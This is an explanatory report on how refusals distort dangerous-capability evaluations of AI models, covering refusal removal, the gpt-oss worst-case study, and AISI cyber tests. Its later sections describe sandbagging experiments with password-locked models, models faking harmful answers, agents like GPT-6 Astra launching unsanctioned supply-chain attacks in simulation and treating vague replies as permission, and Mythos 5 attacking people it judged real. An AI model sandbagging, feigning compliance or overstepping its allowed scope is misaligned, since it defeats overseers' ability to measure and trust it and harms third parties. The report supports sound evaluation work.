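The control should resemble the dangerous test in form. An evaluator can learn little from single-letter answers about how a model will perform when it has to plan a cyberattack over hundreds of steps, so the control for such a test needs to be a long harmless task. The evaluator also has to use the same method of suppressing refusals on the control. A jailbreak affects only the requests that contain it, so a control without the jailbreak would show no damage, however much the jailbreak distorted the answers on the dangerous test.

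Even a well-matched control may miss damage confined to the tested field. Removing a refusal direction changes the model's internal activity most where that direction is most active, which tends to be on requests the model would have refused. Harmless questions activate the direction less, so removing it may hardly affect the answers to them. The deletion experiments from April 2026 also suggest that damage can be this selective, since they impaired the ability to write harmful content far more than the ability to recognize it.

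Evaluators can combine several checks to narrow the gap.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tests of several kinds, including long reasoning | Damage to general ability | Damage confined to the tested field |
| Harmless questions from the same field, or harmless twins of the dangerous tasks | Damage to the knowledge and skills that the field relies on | Damage that appears only when a task looks dangerous |
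| Dangerous items that the model answered before suppression | Damage on the dangerous test itself | Damage on the items it used to refuse |
| Planted refusals on questions with known scores | The cost of overcoming a refusal | Differences between planted and real refusals |
| A count of unfinished and incoherent replies | Breakdowns that look like inability | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| The same further training for a version that doesn't refuse | New ability from the training | Damage that the new ability offsets |
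| A second, unrelated suppression method | Damage specific to one method | Damage common to both |

The most direct comparison would be with a version of the same model that never had refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions for this reason. Without one, an outside evaluator can still learn something by comparing two ways of suppressing refusals. Suppose a model scores 45% on a virology test after the evaluator rewords the questions, and 62% after training that removes refusals but includes no virology. The higher score is the better estimate of what the model could already do, because the rewording probably made it miss some questions it could otherwise have answered. If the training did include virology, the extra 17 points could come from new knowledge.

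## How far apart are scores with and without refusals?

Even for a single model, the gap can be more than 60 percentage points on one test and zero on another. The clearest evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, before and after removing its refusals. The model's score on one biology test rose from about 0% to about 62%. It had never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so refusals made no difference to its scores there.

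### What OpenAI tested

Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, the OpenAI researchers took the attacker's role. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the trainer wants. The resulting anti-refusal version, a helpful-only model, refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept the original's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

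They also made two versions with extra training in a dangerous field. They trained the biology version to search the web and gave it specialist biology data. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a program or system to find a hidden string.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. METR considers this request met because the study charts the anti-refusal version separately. The review was not fully independent, since METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

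### Biology: a large gap on one test out of four

Gryphon Free Response is a set of long-form questions about every stage of creating a biological threat. Another language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. Human experts score roughly 20%. The original gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused, and the version with extra biology training scored well above the experts.

Wallace and colleagues present the scores as charts, so the approximate figures below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an apparently machine-written summary of the study. For example, Papernotes lists OpenAI's closed model o3 as about one point ahead of the biology version on the tacit-knowledge test, but it is one point behind in the paper's text.

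| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Gryphon Free Response | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing and extra biology training added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Expert baseline | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

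On Gryphon Free Response, removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained, or 87%. Browsing added 4.4 points and the extra biology training 4.6. The model was therefore far above the expert baseline before it had any biology training beyond OpenAI's own. Someone who saw only the first and fourth rows could easily mistake the biology training for the source of the ability.

The other three tests are harmless proxies. The tacit-knowledge test covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print, and ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether the model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. The original model rarely refused these questions, and removing its refusals changed the scores by −1.0, −4.0 and +0.7 points.

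These small changes are a useful check on the method. OpenAI confirmed that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, so removing refusals can't explain the four-point fall. The training may have slightly damaged the model, or the fall may be chance, since four points is only about four of the test's 108 questions. Either way, there is no sign of damage large enough to make the Gryphon result badly misleading.

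On the tacit-knowledge test, removing refusals had no effect or slightly lowered the score. The fully trained version scored 7.7 points above the original, but almost all of that gain came from browsing. Without the intermediate scores, a reader could mistake the gain for a modest effect of removing refusals.

The model's advantage over experts also didn't extend to the laboratory tests. It could write detailed answers about biological threats, but even after the extra training it scored about half the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

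More training didn't always produce a higher score. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped OpenAI run four further tests. According to Papernotes, the anti-refusal version scored 42.2% on virology troubleshooting, 38.2% with browsing, and 36.4% with both browsing and extra biology training. The test had only 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge, browsing raised the score from 42.0% to 49.6%, and adding the biology training lowered it to 47.9%. An evaluator looking for the model's highest ability therefore has to test every version, not just the most heavily trained one.

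### Cybersecurity: no refusals to remove

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges at high school, college and professional level, and on five simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. According to Wallace and colleagues, the original version refused none of these tasks, so its low scores were evidence of what it could do with the tools and time it had.

With the extra cybersecurity training, the score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Without hints, no version completed any of the five cyber ranges, and neither did o3.

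Browsing had helped in biology but was of little use in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking knowledge and came instead from wasting time on slow commands, having trouble with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tool use, which may be why further training on hacking challenges added so little.

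The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

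### Were the comparisons fair?

OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything they didn't already have, so it compared the model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. However, the models had not all been treated the same way before the comparison.

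The rival open-weight models also refused questions on Gryphon Free Response, so the researchers used jailbreaks and sampled repeatedly until they had answers that weren't refusals. They did not retrain the rivals or let them browse the web. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make answers worse, so the rivals' scores may be too low.

That bias makes OpenAI's main conclusion more convincing. According to Papernotes, the three rivals scored between 66.6% and 76.8% on Gryphon Free Response. The most comparable gpt-oss version, with refusals removed but no browsing or extra training, scored 62.5%, lower than all three. Even the fully trained version scored only 71.5%, in the middle of the rivals' range. If the rivals' true scores were higher, gpt-oss would have added even less to what attackers could already get.

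On TroubleshootingBench, however, the unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look better. The original gpt-oss scored 23.0%, and the rival models scored between 16.7% and 18.4%. Nobody knows how much the rivals would have gained from browsing and biology training, so we can't tell from the fully trained gpt-oss's score of 25.7% which model an attacker could make the most capable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case.

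The comparison with gpt-oss used a helpful-only version of o3 in biology and the ordinary production version in cybersecurity. Using the production version was considered harmless because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt it refused, its success rate per attempt would have risen by at most 0.7 percentage points, and any increase would have widened its lead over gpt-oss. In biology, o3 did clearly better than gpt-oss on both laboratory tests, even without extra training like that given to gpt-oss.

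OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology material from gpt-oss's training data, so a low biology score might mean that the model had never learned the material. To check this with a better-matched comparison, the researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model that was about as good on general tests but was trained on about twice as much biology data. The two models got similar biology scores, so the reduction in biology data seems to have had little effect and probably doesn't explain much of gpt-oss's weakness on laboratory tests.

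The outside reviewers also proposed scoring closed models' refusals as zero, to help show how much an open model could add where closed models refuse. OpenAI declined. It had found that closed models didn't refuse the harmless proxy tasks, except on Gryphon Free Response, and argued that the result would reveal little about truly malicious work. That is a reasonable objection to using the proxies, but it leaves open how much an open model would help with the requests that closed models refuse, which are the ones where an attacker would have the most to gain from it.

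The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss's ability because it used small training sets and basic tools, and did not restore the missing biology material. Some margins of error were several points wide. OpenAI published only a general account of the training and did not release the altered models, so outsiders can't rerun the tests on them.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Later results suggest that the refusal gap in cybersecurity remained small for some open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The comparison used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several cyber ranges.

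DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI retried these tasks, and a few attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Counting the refusals as failures would probably have lowered the score a little, but AISI reports only the score after retries, so the exact gap is unknown.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

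How AISI handled refusals by the closed models could affect that estimate. If safeguards blocked some of the closed models' attempts, their scores would be too low and the open-weight models would seem closer to them than they were. The post doesn't give the closed models' safeguard settings. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would instead make the lag look longer.

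*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later that month, was clearer about the settings. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to carry out attacks. The agencies tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do.

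Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

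This is a fair comparison of ability, but it doesn't show what people could get from each model at the time. For Kimi K3, the score with safeguards on is probably close to the score without refusals. The assessment gives no scores for the public versions of the American models, which have safeguards on. If those safeguards blocked more than about 58% of the ExploitBench tasks, affecting hard and easy ones equally, the American average would fall below Kimi K3's score. That is possible, since Anthropic's filters blocked a larger share for some models on *GlobeBench*. But ExploitBench is a different test, and other companies' filters may be less strict.

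### Results with safeguards off

The same difficulty arises with a result from December 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges. Both models gained control of the research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

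AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the news reports give no score with the safeguards on, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or a larger budget could raise performance. But the test was easier in some ways than AISI had intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The results may therefore overstate how well the models would do against the network AISI had planned to build.

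Scores for similar models can also differ for reasons unrelated to refusals. Moonshot reported in October 2026 that its new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, while a similar version without risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments. The 9.5-point difference, which nobody outside the company has verified, therefore probably reflects ability the model never acquired. Suppressing refusals wouldn't add that ability, although further training might.

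Switching off a filter doesn't always isolate its effect. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with and without a provider's filter, but only the filtered version reasoned before answering, and the two versions ran on different companies' machines. A difference between their scores could come from the filter, the reasoning or the machines.

### When is the gap large?

Two quantities largely determine the size of the gap: how many items the model refuses, and how well it can answer them once it stops refusing. If refusals count as failures and suppression removes them all, then

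gap = r × a + (1 − r) × d

where *r* is the share of items refused, *a* is the model's accuracy on those items after suppression, and *d* is the change in its accuracy on the items it already answered.

In the earlier chemistry example, *r* is 0.7 and *a* is 80%. If suppression does no damage, *d* is zero and the gap is 56 points. If the model knew none of the answers to the refused questions, the gap would be zero despite the 70 refusals.

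On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss refused essentially every question before it was trained to suppress refusals and scored 62.5% afterward, so the gap was 62.5 points. It refused nothing on ProtocolQA or the cybersecurity tests, so any change in those scores could only come from the training's effect on questions it already answered.

The model could show both extremes because its refusals depended on what a request looked like. The Gryphon Free Response questions are openly about creating biological threats, which OpenAI had trained the model to refuse. Capture-the-flag challenges are common exercises for security students, and the laboratory questions resemble ordinary scientific work. The difference therefore comes at least partly from comparing openly dangerous questions with harmless proxies, and may not reflect a general difference between biology and cybersecurity. A biology test using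 only proxies would have shown almost no gap for gpt-oss, while a cybersecurity test containing openly criminal requests might have shown a large one.

The formula also implies that the gap can't be larger than the refusal rate, unless suppression improves the answers to questions the model didn't refuse. A model that refuses 3% of a test can gain at most three points. If it refuses 60%, the gap could be anything up to 60 points, and the evaluator has to suppress the refusals and rerun the test to measure it.

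## What hidden behaviour can these tests reveal?

The refusal rate limits the gap between the two scores only if the model gives its best answer whenever it answers. Suppose the model that could correctly answer 80 of 100 chemistry questions stops refusing, but deliberately answers 40 of those 80 incorrectly. It scores 40 with a refusal rate of zero, the same result as a model that knows only 40 of the answers.

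A low score or a harmless-looking result can have causes other than refusal or inability, and each needs a different test. The model may be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It may withhold what it knows about certain subjects by giving everyone false or incomplete answers. It may also attempt harmful actions that a classifier blocks before they take effect, so the product looks harmless although the model isn't.

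| What lies behind the result | What the evaluator sees | Likely effect of suppressing the model's refusals | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declined items | Reveals much of the ability | The same items after suppression |
| Sandbagging | Believable mistakes | Often none | Training on a correct example of the task |
| Withheld knowledge | False, slanted or incomplete answers | Fewer open refusals, but some false answers remain | Questions whose answers can be checked against outside facts |
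| Actions that a classifier blocks | An exchange that ends early | None while the classifier stays on | The same situation in a simulation with classifiers off |

### Answers that only look harmful

Some models respond to dangerous requests with text that looks harmful but contains errors that make it useless. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, call this strategic dishonesty. In one of their examples, the model QwQ-32B listed chemicals and described how to make them, but two of the chemicals don't exist.

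The researchers gave more than 80 models plainly harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. They showed each model examples of all three, then had it reason about the choice and write the response. Many models preferred to fake. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more often, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The researchers found that the type of training, the use of step-by-step reasoning and a general tendency to lie did not explain the differences. An evaluator therefore can't predict whether a model will fake from its family or its other behaviour.

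The researchers offered faking as an option, so these results don't show how often models do it unprompted. Panfilov and colleagues do cite unprompted cases, from tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model appeared to comply with a jailbreak but actually gave a safe answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write fake answers, then ran them through eight automated graders that other researchers use to judge whether a jailbreak has worked. All eight counted fakes as successful jailbreaks, including StrongReject and HarmScore, which are supposed to distinguish a willing answer from an accurate one. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. LlamaGuard did best, but it was already known to miss a great deal of truly harmful text, so its result here is not strong evidence that it is a good grader.

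Fake answers can distort a capability score in either direction. If the grader rewards detailed, confident text, it will give the model credit for a recipe that doesn't work, and the score will be too high. A grader with a reliable answer key will mark the recipe wrong, but the score will be too low if the model could have given a correct one. The refusal rate is zero in both cases, so evaluators can't use it to detect the problem.

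Panfilov and colleagues had more success with probes, which are simple statistical tests that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. They checked the probes on maths problems, where a wrong answer is easy to prove. When told to deceive the user, QwQ-32B sometimes solved the problem correctly anyway and sometimes gave a wrong answer that it hadn't given before that instruction. The probes separated the two cases, and the model's fake answers to harmful requests looked like its deliberately wrong maths. The method was reliable in larger models, but outside evaluators of closed models can seldom use it.

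### Experiments with a known hidden ability

Researchers can't easily tell whether a test can detect sandbagging unless they know what the model is hiding, so they hide an ability themselves. They train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether an evaluator without the password can recover the ability. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

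Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. Without examples, they could often recover it by rewarding the model for better answers, though less reliably. A harder version of the lock also trains the model's internal activity to differ when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses models with each version of the lock and reports that starting the answer for the model partly recovers the hidden ability.

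None of these experiments shows how often an evaluator would accuse an honest model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this at AISI with two teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Two were:

- Cedar, made from Llama 3.3 70B, which imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tests unless it received the password;
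- Oak, made from the same model, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a tiny change in the formatting of the list of tools, from four spaces of indentation to two.

The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

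In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models with more than 90% confidence and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the team may have exaggerated its confidence. Yew looked suspicious mainly because it did worse than the team expected of a model its size. Prompting also misled the team because it raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores.

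The second phase allowed 80 more person-hours and further training. The blue team took one example of a stronger model completing a test item and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team identified it correctly. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and wrongly cleared Oak, which it had caught in the first phase. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking example, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

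Training on one example also improved honest models. It raised the score of Baobab, the model with the double negatives, by 10 points on a graduate-level science test, and the score of the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points on reasoning puzzles. A large gain from training is a good reason to report the higher score, but it is poor evidence that the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on removing possible underperformance, which is easier than proving it.

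### Did removing refusals recover the ability?

In the AISI experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and refusal rates quickly fell to nearly zero. The training did not reveal hidden capabilities in the sandbagging models. None of them improved, and most scores fell. The researchers tried other training settings after the auditing game, with no better results.

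Earlier studies had more success than the AISI study. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) was among those that recovered locked abilities by training models not to refuse. The results probably differ because the earlier studies often used training material much closer to the tests, which makes both success and the chance that the model learned something new more likely. Both *The Elicitation Game* and the AISI study found that a few examples of the tested task can unlock a password-locked model.

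Even training on examples can miss sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar on an example from one test, its scores usually rose on the others too, because it underperformed almost everywhere. Oak improved on the hacking challenges only when the example was itself a hacking challenge. So an evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks and sees no change on a dangerous test can't rule out sandbagging confined to that test. For some dangerous tasks, a correct example may not exist, or the evaluator may not want to create one.

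It is also unclear how well the results apply to models that sandbag for their own reasons. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about whether or how to do it. A model that did reason about this might reveal its sandbagging in its chain of thought, or it might adapt and resist further training. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and a single game with five models is far too small to give a detection rate.

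### Censored facts as a test case

Politically censored models offer a more natural test of hidden knowledge, because nobody created them for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A researcher can check the answers against other sources without expertise in weapons or hacking.

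For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test questions on 12 such subjects. They collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, keeping only those that appeared in at least three of 20 answers and that a different model judged correct. The main tests used two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

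The researchers chose questions that the models often answered falsely over questions that the models always refused. They expect removing the models' refusal direction would have largely solved the problem if they had chosen only refused questions. False answers are harder to deal with, as the altered Qwen3.5's slanted replies showed.

The biggest improvement came from training the smaller model on general examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the retrained model revealed 73%. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the model must have learned them earlier. Their conclusion is convincing for specific facts. A model might guess that people light candles to remember the Tiananmen protests, but it could hardly guess that they use the image of "Tank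 Man".

Methods that needed no training also worked well, such as filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Even ordinary conversations on random subjects helped, which suggests that this method works partly by disrupting the model's tendency to censor, not only by encouraging honesty. The method also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, as did having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. But no method removed all the false answers, and having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked in earlier studies of artificial secrets, made the answers less honest.

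The censored models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another model's and asked whether it was true, the censored models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. An evaluator could use this quick check as a warning sign on other subjects, but would also need other evidence, because recognising a false statement takes less knowledge than producing the true one.

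These results may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Recalling a historical fact is different from carrying out a long technical task, and political censorship may be shallower than a developer's safety training. The list of facts also came from a model, so it probably has some errors and gaps. But the study shows that a commercially released model can answer fluently, rarely refuse and still withhold most of the information it has about a subject.

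### Actions that a classifier would have blocked

The examples so far have involved hidden knowledge or skill. A classifier can also hide what a model attempts to do, which evaluators can see by turning the classifier off in a setting where nothing real can be harmed. AISI published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 100 scenarios, written by a language model, in which an AI agent faces a difficult hacking exercise. The instructions named certain parts of a network as fair targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the agent seemed to have been given internet access by accident. The internet access was simulated, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the result of each command. The researchers ran each scenario five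 times, for up to 200 turns.

The researchers tested whether the agent, Astra, would attack outsiders to solve the exercise. In the most serious runs, without being asked, it attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. Astra picked a public software project outside the exercise, created a false identity, and submitted code to the project's maintainer with an explanation that hid the code's purpose.

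According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced only some of the scenarios. Many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open an account, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early tests and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Each request got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The two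 older models never asked. Some of the behaviour may therefore have occurred because Astra misread unclear limits, although it sometimes attacked after reasoning that the target was out of bounds.

These figures describe what the models attempted and don't measure ability, because a model that never tries a supply-chain attack may still be able to carry one out, and because another model decided whether each simulated step succeeded. In the Zero Energy test, by contrast, AISI told the models to take control of a network, and Help Net Security reports that they had to recover an administrator's password data to succeed.

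The figures also don't describe the deployed product. Souly and colleagues turned off only OpenAI's classifiers, which they think would probably have blocked much of the activity, and left Astra's own training in place. The test therefore shows what the model attempted without the classifiers, not how often such attacks get through to the real world.

The main uncertainty is whether Astra treated the scenarios as real. It often reasoned about this, and the researchers believe recognising a simulation may have encouraged some of the attacks. OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the opposite of AISI's ranking. Both findings can be correct, since AISI built its scenarios around one kind of failure that had already occurred in testing. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed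 failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What models answer and what they do

Another AISI study gives a reason not to rely on questions alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation with classifiers off. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

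With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was not allowed. With 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

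A test that counts how often a model refuses harmful questions would have missed this, because Mythos 5 gave the right answers and behaved differently only when it had a long task to finish.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved well partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it. They left Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that its real targets were simulated.

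### Was it there before the intervention?

An ability or behaviour that appears after an evaluator changes something may come from the change rather than from the original model. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. If the password unlocked everything the red team had locked, the other 22 points came from the training. An evaluator who lacked the password and treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have reported nearly three times as much hidden ability as Oak had. On tic-tac-toe, a single example took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to copy the winning moves.

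Suppressing refusals can also create bad behaviour. Fafuła's altered models became more optimistic about share prices, on a task they had never refused, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against open refusals could teach a model to underperform quietly. The evaluator would then see the refusal rate fall to zero while the score stayed low, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

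How much a change in behaviour reveals about the original model depends on what the intervention could have added. Switching off a classifier leaves the model unchanged, so an attack that follows is the model's own behaviour, though the situation may be unusual. Training on unrelated material can't supply specific facts, so the censorship results are persuasive evidence of what the model already knew, but such training could still change how the model behaves. Training on the tested task can supply both the skill and the answer, so it provides the weakest evidence about the original model.

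An evaluator can also look for signs of the ability in the unaltered model. Casademunt and colleagues had such evidence because their censored models occasionally gave correct answers to questions they usually answered falsely. If a model solves a dangerous task once in 50 attempts before any intervention and 30 times in 50 afterwards, the intervention probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it never succeeds beforehand, the evaluator can give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training is the more likely source of the ability.

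## How should the two scores be set side by side?

When an evaluator has run one test with and without refusals, readers need both scores and the counts behind them. Either score alone, or only the difference between them, can mislead. The counts show how much of the difference came from refusals and how much is still unexplained.

### Three counts and what they give

For each version of the model, the evaluator counts the items in the test (*N*), the items that the model refused or a classifier blocked (*R*), and the items the model got right (*C*). Then

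score over all items = C ÷ N

refusal rate = R ÷ N

accuracy on answered items = C ÷ (N − R)

lower bound = C ÷ N

upper bound = (C + R) ÷ N

The bounds are the lowest and highest scores the model could have had if it had answered everything. For the lower bound, every refused item counts as wrong, which gives the score over all items. For the upper bound, every refused item counts as right. The difference between the bounds equals the refusal rate. If the grader gives partial credit, *C* is the total credit earned, and the upper bound adds full marks for each refused item.

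Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Claude Fable 5 the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a multiple-choice test modelled on the US medical licensing exam. It refused 222 (17.4%) and got 1,015 right, which is 79.7% of all the questions and 96.6% of those it answered. Its lower bound, which counts every refusal as wrong, is therefore 79.7%, and its upper bound, which counts every refusal as right, is 97.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused almost nothing and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%, so Fable 5 ranks last of the four on its lower bound and first on its upper bound.

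### Why accuracy on answered items can mislead

It is tempting to settle the matter by leaving the refusals out. That gives the right answer only if the model would have done equally well on the items it refused. Otherwise

error = refusal rate × (accuracy on answered items − accuracy the model would have had on refused items)

A model that refuses 60% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right might have scored 60% on the whole test if it had refused nothing. If it could have answered only 40% of the refused items correctly, it would have scored 48%, so its score on the answered items alone would be 12 points too high. If the refused items were easier than the rest, that score would be too low.

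Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark once refusals are set aside. But they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. A reader can test the claim by working out how well Fable 5 would have had to do on the refused questions to draw level:

break-even accuracy = (rival's score − model's score over all items) ÷ refusal rate

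On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, Fable 5 refused 200 of 1,000 questions and scored 65.0% overall, with refusals counted as wrong. To match the best rival's 76.6%, it would have had to get 58% of the refused questions right. It got 81% of the others right, so the claim that it would have matched the rival had it answered every question is fairly safe. On MedQA, it would have had to get about 93% of the refused questions right to match GPT-5, so the same claim is much less safe.

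Some evidence suggests that the refused MedQA questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. Fable 5 gave only 36 wrong answers, so at least 179 of those 215 were refusals, or about 81% of everything it refused. Fable 5 probably could have answered most of the refused questions correctly, though the counts don't show whether it would have reached 93%.

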